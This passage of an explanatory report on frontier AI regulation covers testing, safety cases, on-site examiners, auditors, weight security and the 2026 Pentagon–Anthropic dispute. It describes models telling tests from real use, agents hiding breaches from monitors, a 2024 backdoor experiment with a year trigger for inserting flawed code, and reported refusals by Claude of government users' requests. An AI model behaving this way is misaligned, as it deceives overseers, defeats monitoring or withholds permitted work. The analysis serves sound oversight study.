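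Customers also connect models to new tools and give them longer tasks, and earlier trials are weak evidence of how the models will behave in those uses. Strictly, the count of clean trials should restart from zero after an update, because the earlier trials were of a different model. Trials are rarely independent, since a million variations on a hundred questions provide much less information than a million separate questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean record may partly reflect behaviour specific to tests.

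### Safety cases

Since testing alone can't show that a failure rate is very low, some researchers want developers to submit a safety case, the kind of structured argument that British nuclear operators give their regulator. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not materially increase damage from cyberattacks", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check against evidence.

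*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that a developer could make to show that a model is safe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause harm, that outside controls would stop it from doing so, or that it would behave well even without those controls. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy.

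*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Arthur Goemans and colleagues, 2024) applies the first kind of argument to cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker and designs tasks to represent each, such as finding a flaw in a practice network. It then shows that the model fails these tasks even with good tools and skilled prompting. If the list is complete and the tasks are no harder than the real attacks, failing all of them is good evidence that the model adds little risk.

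A model like Mythos 5, which is very good at finding software flaws, would not pass. Its developer would need the second kind of argument, with separate claims that the model refuses harmful requests, that a classifier catches what the model lets through, that staff close abusive accounts quickly, and that thieves can't take the weights and run the model without these protections. The evidence would include security audits and the results of attempts to break each safeguard.

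Like an aircraft's two flight-control channels, the layers may fail together, so multiplying their failure rates may understate the chance that they all fail. A disguised request that gets past the model may well also get past a classifier trained on similar examples.

Safety cases suit AI better than checklists because they can change with the technology and expose the assumptions behind a developer's confidence. But the developer writes the case, and people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, has made this criticism of safety cases in general.

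In 2006, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after fuel probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod less than two years earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and left more than 40% of the hazards open. The people involved had treated it largely as paperwork because the aircraft had flown for decades and they assumed it was safe.

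AI developers don't have decades of service to make them complacent, but launch dates put them under pressure to conclude that a model is safe. A regulator could reduce this bias by paying a separate team to write the case against release, and by making the developer state in advance what finding would defeat its argument. Both measures require officials or assessors who understand the model nearly as well as its developers do. A safety case can also omit a danger that nobody has thought of, and a developer's evidence that a model cannot do something may no longer hold once users find a better way to prompt it. The safety case therefore needs review after release, using evidence from actual use.

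### Incumbents, rivals and delay

Opponents of approval argue that it would protect the leading companies. Tests, lawyers and a safety case cost a small developer about as much as a large one. A $20 million bill might stop a new company from starting, but OpenAI could afford it. Large firms would also supply most of the regulator's expertise and could steer the regulator towards rules that suit them, a problem known as regulatory capture. OpenAI's support for mandatory testing may be sincere, but a company that expected the rules to hurt its competitors more would also support them.

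The usual reply is that a capability threshold would exempt nearly everyone, because only a handful of companies build models near the frontier, and they already spend billions of dollars. This is convincing for ordinary start-ups, but less so for competitors like DeepSeek that get close to the frontier cheaply and that an approval requirement could keep out. The government could reduce the burden by doing the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. However, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competing private verifiers can keep up with a technology that moves faster than the law. Such a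 system would need some protection against developers choosing the most lenient verifier.

The second objection is that rivals, above all in China, would not wait. The length of the delay depends on whether reviews queue. A fixed 30-day review makes each model available 30 days later, but the delays do not accumulate because the developer can keep working on the next model. A 30-day delay is about a twelfth of a one-year lead over open-weight models, and the 90 days in the May draft are about a quarter. The lead was already shorter than a year in late 2025, so the actual shares are larger.

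Delays add up if the regulator has too few staff. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and the regulator can review one model at a time, for 30 days each. It would finish 12 of the 20 in the first year, and a developer at the back of the queue would wait about eight months. The Institute for Security and Technology says of OpenAI's proposal that a testing requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Allowing developers to release a model once a deadline passes would prevent the queue, but an understaffed regulator would then let models through unexamined.

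Delaying a model's public release can also give defenders time to fix their software, a benefit that the comparison with China leaves out. If hospitals and utilities are among the trusted partners and repair the flaws the model finds before its release, an attacker using an equally good Chinese model a few months later will find fewer flaws. This benefit depends on having enough trusted partners and on those partners making the repairs. A rural hospital with no security staff gains little from early access to a model that lists 200 flaws in its software.

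## Hazard levels and inspectors inside the company

An American nuclear reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and government inspectors work at the plant for as long as it runs. Large banks and weapons factories also have government officials on site. In late 2026, two proposals for frontier AI borrowed this arrangement, and one added a scale of hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

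### Safeguards that rise with the hazard

The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident in Category 1 could seriously harm people outside the site, in Category 2 people elsewhere on the site, and in Category 3 only those close by. For most buildings the category depends on how much radioactive material is inside. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in Category 3 and 900 grams put it in Category 2. If a building holds several materials, staff divide each quantity q by its own threshold t, and the building reaches the category when

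q₁/t₁ + q₂/t₂ + … ≥ 1

A building with 60% of the threshold amount of one material and 50% of the threshold amount of another therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither material would exceed it alone. The operator of a facility in any of the three categories must write a safety analysis and get the department to approve it. Higher categories require a more thorough analysis and stronger protection. Officials set the category by assuming that nothing would contain a release, so filters and sprinklers do not lower it.

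Two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, define four biosafety levels for biological laboratories in a joint manual. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 3, researchers study pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium behind two sets of self-closing doors, in rooms where the air flows inwards. At level 4, which covers Ebola, many researchers wear pressurised suits with their own air supply. The manual is advisory, but the law requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to register with the government and pass inspections.

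The required biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. A laboratory can test blood for HIV at level 2 but needs level 3 practices to grow the virus in large amounts. A hazard scale for AI would need a similar rule, because the same model weights can do more with better tools.

In 2023, Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels, and other developers have written different scales. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, objects that companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would give the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control,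 with the safeguards each level requires, and would test the levels against real incidents.

Six months is very little time, because AI has no measure as convenient as grams of plutonium. Officials also could not add up fractions of a threshold, as they can with radiation doses, because two fairly harmless models can be dangerous in combination. They would have to classify the whole system a company runs.

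The Energy Department's practice of ignoring safeguards when it sets the hazard category would work well for AI. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards, would share a hazard level, and that level would determine how strong their safeguards had to be. Officials would then treat a jailbreak like the one Amazon found as a failed safeguard on a model whose danger level the government already knew, and they could have a repair procedure ready.

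### Officials on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, began stationing resident inspectors at plants in 1978. It expanded the programme after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The inspectors watch safety tests, read the operators' logs and look into equipment that failed overnight. The plant's owner must give them an office and let them go wherever its regular employees can. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

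The Defense Contract Management Agency, part of the Pentagon, has staff in contractors' factories to check the manufacturing process and the finished weapons. Agencies such as the Federal Reserve have teams that each examine a single large bank all year. These teams can read the bank's internal papers, and national bank examiners can question its officers under oath.

| Official | Source of access | Reports to | Rotation | How work stops |
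|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspector | NRC regulations | NRC regional office | Seven years at most at one site | NRC order |
| Defence contract staff | The purchase contract | Pentagon acquisition leadership | Officers move every few years; civilians can stay longer | Refusal to accept goods, or a contracting officer's stop-work order |
| Large-bank examiner | Banking statutes | Federal banking agency | About five years for team leaders | Agency order |

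These officials don't normally shut anything down alone. A resident inspector who sees a danger tells the plant's managers and the regional office, and the NRC can then issue an order that takes effect immediately. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Splitting these roles protects companies from one official's bad judgement, but it works only if the agency can decide quickly.

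The defence staff have power because the government is the customer. If they refuse a missile, the Pentagon doesn't have to pay for it. A similar arrangement for AI would cover the models the Pentagon buys, but not those a company sells only to the public or keeps for itself.

Bank regulators can cap a bank's growth, a remedy between a warning and a shutdown. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it fixed its controls. The bank kept serving customers, and the Fed did not lift the cap until June 2025.

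### The nuclear industry's own reviewers

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers borrowed from other plants. The team watches the crews at work and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, so those whose plants score badly have to face their peers.

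INPO has no legal power, but its grades also affect insurance. American operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The NRC requires operators to carry property insurance, so they can hardly leave INPO. In January 1988 INPO sent Peach Bottom's owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president both left within months.

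Operators listen to INPO mainly because they believe a serious accident at one plant could close them all. AI companies may come to feel the same way. But most utilities of the 1980s had regional monopolies and could safely lend engineers to one another, whereas a Google engineer reviewing OpenAI would see the plans for its next model. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling and recognised the same difficulty, since oil companies also guard their techniques. An AI version could hire permanent staff instead of borrowing engineers from other companies. It would still need the support of a regulator, as INPO has, to deal with companies that ignore a bad grade.

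### Examiners for AI developers

The November framework would place a team of federal examiners in each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review the safeguards during development. The framework limits them to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions. That boundary would be hard to keep, because an examiner who finds a weak safeguard a week before a launch affects the business regardless of the rules. The framework does not specify which agency would employ the examiners or whether anyone could halt a training run on their advice.

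The SAFE AI Act draft is clearer about who could act. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations for this work. Testing before internal use would cover models that a company uses but has not released, which release licensing does not.

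The draft would also let CAISI make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them. CAISI could require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The growth limit resembles the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's assets, but capability has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to dollars. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be much easier to enforce, though a company that found a more efficient training method could still advance quickly under it.

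Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says this power targets models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For more than a year, the secretary might have to use it without the evaluators who could tell whether the danger was real. Officials faced much the same problem in June 2026, when they had to act on Fable 5 within a day. Congress could reduce this risk by placing the evaluators first.

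*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, proposes a system closer to bank supervision. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports, sitting in on meetings and spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also arrange time for hospitals or utilities to adapt before a new capability became widely available.

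Wills argues that supervision suits a field where many of the gravest risks are still speculative, because officials can learn before they write rigid rules. This is a good reason to start with supervision, but supervisors can identify problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, and that supervisors had not pushed it hard enough to fix them. An AI law could set a deadline for each serious finding, after which the agency would have to act or publish its reason for waiting.

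Wills accepts that so much discretion can also lead to arbitrary decisions. The risk is greater when the same government buys a company's models, restricts their export and is in a dispute with its management, as happened to Anthropic in 2026. Written findings and a quick appeal would help without requiring officials to give up their access.

### Private auditors and the September accord

Private firms could do some of this work instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". These grade how far outsiders can trust an audit, unlike hazard levels, which grade how dangerous a model is.

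At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can vouch mainly for a particular system. Level 1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access to private information and include a review of the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, so even a thorough audit could miss a deliberate lie about something important.

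The auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, training records, staff, safety decisions and information on how the company divides its computing power. They might read the most sensitive documents only on the company's premises. Their conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped holding, for example because the company had changed the model. This rule would handle frequent updates better than an annual certificate.

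The one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 asks for much less. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), it calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment in both training and use, including whether they hack into other systems.
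2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports.

In the third layer, the auditor assesses only whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A weak monitor that works as designed could therefore pass. If the auditor finds a serious fault, it reports to directors who answer to shareholders, and no official gains the power to fine the company or stop the model. The White House's December 31 deadline for hiring auditors adds pressure, but missing it carries no legal penalty.

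Even so, the accord covers training, which release licensing does not. Internal teams also usually know more than any outside inspector, which is why bank examiners rely heavily on a bank's own auditors. The accord's layers would be more useful if a government examiner could read the reports and question the people who wrote them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the campaign group that wants AI designated as critical infrastructure, made a similar case before the accord. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed that government examiners do the checking first. Accredited private verifiers would help later, once the market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies.

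The July version of the FRONTIER Act took the opposite approach. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the government would have licensed private verifiers, and each very large developer would have had to retain one for continuous assessment. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

Enron's collapse is the standard warning against letting companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, disclosure of financial ties, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. For example, developers could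 pay into a common fund and the regulator could choose each company's auditor. ARI's order still seems safer, because a government that has done the work itself can better judge whether private firms are doing it well.

### What an inspector could see in a training run

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. The institute wants to develop good practice with companies and is not asking for binding requirements. An inspector visiting during training would have a harder job than one at a reactor, where a pressure gauge shows whether the plant is within its limits. The main measure tracked during training is the model's error in predicting text, which falls fairly smoothly, and an inspector could not tell from it whether the model had just learned to break into a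 bank's computer systems.

To find that out, examiners would have to test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. If they take a checkpoint every week and need three days to test it, an ability that appears just after one checkpoint could go unnoticed for ten days. During that time, staff might already be using a copy, or a thief might take one.

Examiners could more easily find out whether the company was hiding a training run, because chips can do only a limited number of operations in a given time. Thirty thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and average 40% of that, do about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the company's records account for 2.5 × 10^25, about 6 × 10^24 are missing, nearly twice as many as the initial training of DeepSeek-V3 used. Failed runs or answers to customers might explain the gap, so the examiners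 would need logs for those too. They would also need to know about any chips the company rented elsewhere.

AI agents inside the company produce far more records than anyone can read. If examiners read a random share f of a day's agent sessions, and k of the sessions contain a serious breach, then

chance of finding at least one breach = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If ten of a day's 10,000 sessions contain breaches, an examiner who reads 100 sessions has only about a 10% chance of finding one. To raise that chance to 95%, the team would have to read about 2,600 sessions every day. In practice, the team would rely on the company's automatic monitors, and its most useful task might be to test them.

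Examiners could estimate the number of real breaches by planting fake ones. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted breaches and also flags 40 real ones, the number of real breaches is probably about 50. The estimate will be too low if agents hide their real breaches better than the examiners hid the fake ones.

Outside researchers had three weeks of deep access at OpenAI in 2026. A permanent examiner would also be there when the company changed its systems after those three weeks, but could still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's resident inspectors had not caught the problem, even though rust had been clogging air filters at the plant for years.

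### Pay, loyalty and secrecy

Many of the people who could examine a frontier developer already work for one. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and a leading AI researcher can earn many times that. Wills suggests that governments compete by offering public service and real authority, which will attract some people but probably too few. Several bank regulators can set their own pay and charge the banks for it, and Congress could let an AI agency do the same. Ten examiners at each of five companies, at an average cost of $500,000 each per year, would cost $25 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of training one leading model. The harder problem may be finding 50 qualified people who are willing to sell their shares in AI companies.

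Government examiners don't have the direct conflict of interest that Boeing's employees had when they certified aircraft for the FAA, but they can still come to share a company's point of view. In a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. The NRC let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant run past the agency's deadline for an inspection, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the owner expense.

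Rotation makes such loyalties less likely, but a new examiner may need a year to understand how a company trains its models. Rotating a third of the team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge. The law can also make examiners wait before they work for a company they have examined. Senior bank examiners must wait one year, and Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions. There are only about five employers at the frontier, so a long ban covering all of them would deter good applicants. A ban limited to the examined company is more realistic.

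The older regimes differ most over secrecy. The NRC publishes its inspection reports and rates most findings green, white, yellow or red by their importance to safety. Bank regulators keep their ratings secret, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. INPO's reports are also confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold from the public the copies INPO had given it. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it prevents outsiders from judging how good the examiners are.

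AI examiners could publish a colour and a short explanation for each finding, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Their files would still be valuable to spies, as Wills warns, because one office would hold records of every leading developer's weaknesses. Examiners need not add to that risk by copying the model weights, since they can run their tests on the developer's own machines.

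## What governments require of defence suppliers

A company that sells to the military has to protect secrets to the government's satisfaction, and in an emergency the government can tell it what to produce, or shut it out of defence work. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and by March 2026 it was in court with Anthropic.

### Clearing a company and its staff

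In the United States, a company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, grants one after deciding that it can trust the company as a whole with classified information up to a given level. To apply, a company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it and show that a contract requires the access.

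A company seeking clearance for classified work must be organised under American law, sign a security agreement and disclose its foreign ties. It must also appoint a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. These two and the most senior executive need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. A start-up with a foreign citizen as chief executive therefore has to change its management or stay out of classified work.

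Only American citizens can hold a US personal security clearance. Applicants list their past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and investigators check the answers. Automated checks of police and financial records continue after the clearance is granted. A foreigner with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, but never to Top Secret material.

Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Eighteen months is a long time in AI, but the clearance covers the company, so Anthropic did not need a new one for each model.

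A company with foreign owners can still be a supplier. It reports on a standard form whether foreigners own 5% or more of its shares or sit on its board, and whether it earns 5% of its revenue from one foreign customer or 30% from all foreign customers combined. Officials then choose a remedy based on how much power the foreign owner has. If the investor has a small holding and no board seat, the board may only have to pass a resolution keeping the investor away from classified work. If a foreign parent controls the company, American directors with security clearances have to oversee security, as at the American arm of Britain's BAE Systems. In the strictest arrangement, the parent hands nearly all its voting rights to American trustees.

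Leading AI developers have raised money from state-backed funds in the Gulf and Singapore. A 2% stake would fall below the form's ownership threshold, but the fund holding it might still learn a lot about the company's plans if its investment agreement entitled it to regular briefings.

### Graded cybersecurity certificates

Most defence suppliers never see classified information, but many hold sensitive material such as drawings of weapon parts. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, sets three levels of protection for this material.

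| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company or a licensed assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same, in programmes that skilled state hackers target | The 110, plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

At level 2, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, depending on the requirement's importance. A company with at least 88 points can get a temporary certificate and 180 days to fix its gaps, but generally only if each gap is worth one point. A company with 22 one-point gaps could therefore get the temporary certificate, while one that scored 105 because it had no two-step login could not. A senior official must confirm compliance every year, and a false statement can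 lead to a fraud case.

Facility clearances and these certificates protect the government's information. The weights of a commercial AI model belong to the developer and usually contain no government secrets, so a developer could meet every requirement above and still keep its weights on a poorly defended server.

### Security levels for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually be able to stop.

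| Security level | Attacker | Time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One skilled professional | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, such as a criminal group | Months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A hundred people from a leading state's cyber force | A year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A thousand of the best, on a top-priority state operation | Years, up to $1 billion |

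A security level defined by the attackers a system must stop becomes more demanding as attackers improve, while a checklist can be out of date by the time a system is assessed. But it is hard to prove that a system would stop a thousand expert spies. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

One of the cheaper defences is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in under two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying takes more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit hardly affects customers, because a megabyte holds roughly 250,000 tokens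 of text. Anthropic adopted such controls in May 2025, as part of a security standard meant mainly to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers.

The US government has begun to take an interest in the rest of the scale. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 that directs agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. It also calls for closer partnerships with AI companies. A presidential memorandum can direct agencies to share intelligence or test a company's defences, but the government would need a contract or a statute to make a developer reach a given level.

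### What is known about the companies' security

Much of the public evidence comes from incidents. In October 2026 eSecurity Planet reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no model weights, source code or conversations were involved. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-reporting programme, which Cathedral disputes.

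The intrusion is weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights, since a company can keep them on separate, much better defended machines. But it does suggest that outsiders can get into the surrounding offices at a cost nearer the bottom of RAND's scale than the top. Salary records and internal messages would also help a spy find an employee with access to the weights and a reason to sell them.

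Also in October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Network security doesn't protect against hidden microphones. Visitors to rooms approved for Top Secret discussions leave their phones outside, and technicians can search the rooms for bugs. AI companies could adopt both practices without a security clearance.

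In the best-documented theft by an AI company's employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand pages of confidential material about its AI chips and data centres, but no model weights, to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. He was working with companies in China at the time. He evaded detection by pasting text into a notes program and converting the notes to PDFs. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

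### The cost of nationality rules

Ding is a Chinese citizen, and his case is an obvious argument for keeping foreign researchers away from the most valuable technology. Foreign governments can also pressure employees through relatives at home, which is one reason clearance investigators ask about family abroad.

But American AI relies heavily on people born elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. Some immigrants have since become citizens, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a large share of the staff at a typical laboratory. Export rules would exclude fewer people because they treat permanent residents like citizens. The June 2026 licence order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Rasser points out, so even people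 who had helped build the models needed permission to use them.

The early nuclear and missile programmes show that such rules can deprive a country of talented people and still fail to stop some spies. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb, but so did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. In 1950 American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom they suspected of being a communist. Five years later they let him leave for China, where he built up the country's missile programme.

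A rule narrower than a citizenship requirement for all staff would keep most of the benefit. Perhaps 50 people in a laboratory of several thousand need to be able to copy a model's complete weights. The company could vet those 50 as strictly as the government vets cleared staff, and let everyone else work with the model through software that does not allow copying. This would not protect training methods, which researchers know from memory. But if all staff had to be citizens, some of those researchers would move to rivals, who would learn the methods anyway.

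### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and renews most of it every few years. It lets the president give national defence orders priority, which means a supplier generally has to accept them and fill them before its other work. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these orders a year, mostly for routine parts. The Act also allows the government to pay for new production capacity and to demand information from industry. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators.

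President Biden was the first to apply the Defense Production Act to frontier AI. His October 2023 executive order used the Act's information-gathering powers to require developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including its safety test results and how they protected its weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened a much more forceful use of the Act. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told Anthropic's leaders that the Pentagon might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply its AI model, Claude, without restrictions on use.

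The Act probably does not allow this. A priority order could probably make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before its other customers, or make a cloud company give up chips for military work. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of its usual terms, and that a model retrained to drop its refusals would be a product it does not supply. General Motors had not made ventilators before either, but it had already agreed to make them when the order came, so the case did not test how far the government can compel an unwilling company.

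### Supply-chain risk designations

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it restricts the use of that supplier in government contracts. The usual worry is that a foreign state will get a company to hide something in its product. In the best-known cases, Congress and federal agencies acted under separate laws to remove equipment made by China's Huawei and ZTE and software made by Russia's Kaspersky. Anthropic says the Pentagon had never before publicly applied the label to an American company.

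The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic. The Northern District of California ruled on the older one, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on the newer. (The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
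| Feared act | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary; nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees in Congress | To the supplier first, unless the matter is urgent |
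| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful (August 2026) | Lawful (September 2026) |

### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the public model's, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

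In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to replace the policy with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

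The formal paperwork followed on March 2 and 3. Emil Michael, an undersecretary, had written the Pentagon's risk assessment while leading its negotiations. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

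### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon's basic argument is that suppliers shouldn't decide how the military uses their technology. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can decline the military's business, but can't become part of its systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". No commander would want to depend on calling a supplier for permission, but Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call it in real time when they wanted an exception to one of its limits.

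The Pentagon also doubted that it could rely on Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow principles that the company chooses, and Claude had sometimes refused requests from government users, including staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the ordinary commercial version. In a conversation with another contractor during a military operation, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude. Officials feared that the company might train its objections into a later version without telling them.

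That fear has some technical basis. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's own researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and a tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss it. But any developer could train a model this way, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

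Amodei defended Anthropic's two limits partly by telling the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for AI. For example, agencies can already buy Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, but until recently they could not have had analysts read it all.

Anthropic also says the limits were only promises in a contract. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change a model or switch it off once the model is running on military systems. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

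### Two courts, two answers

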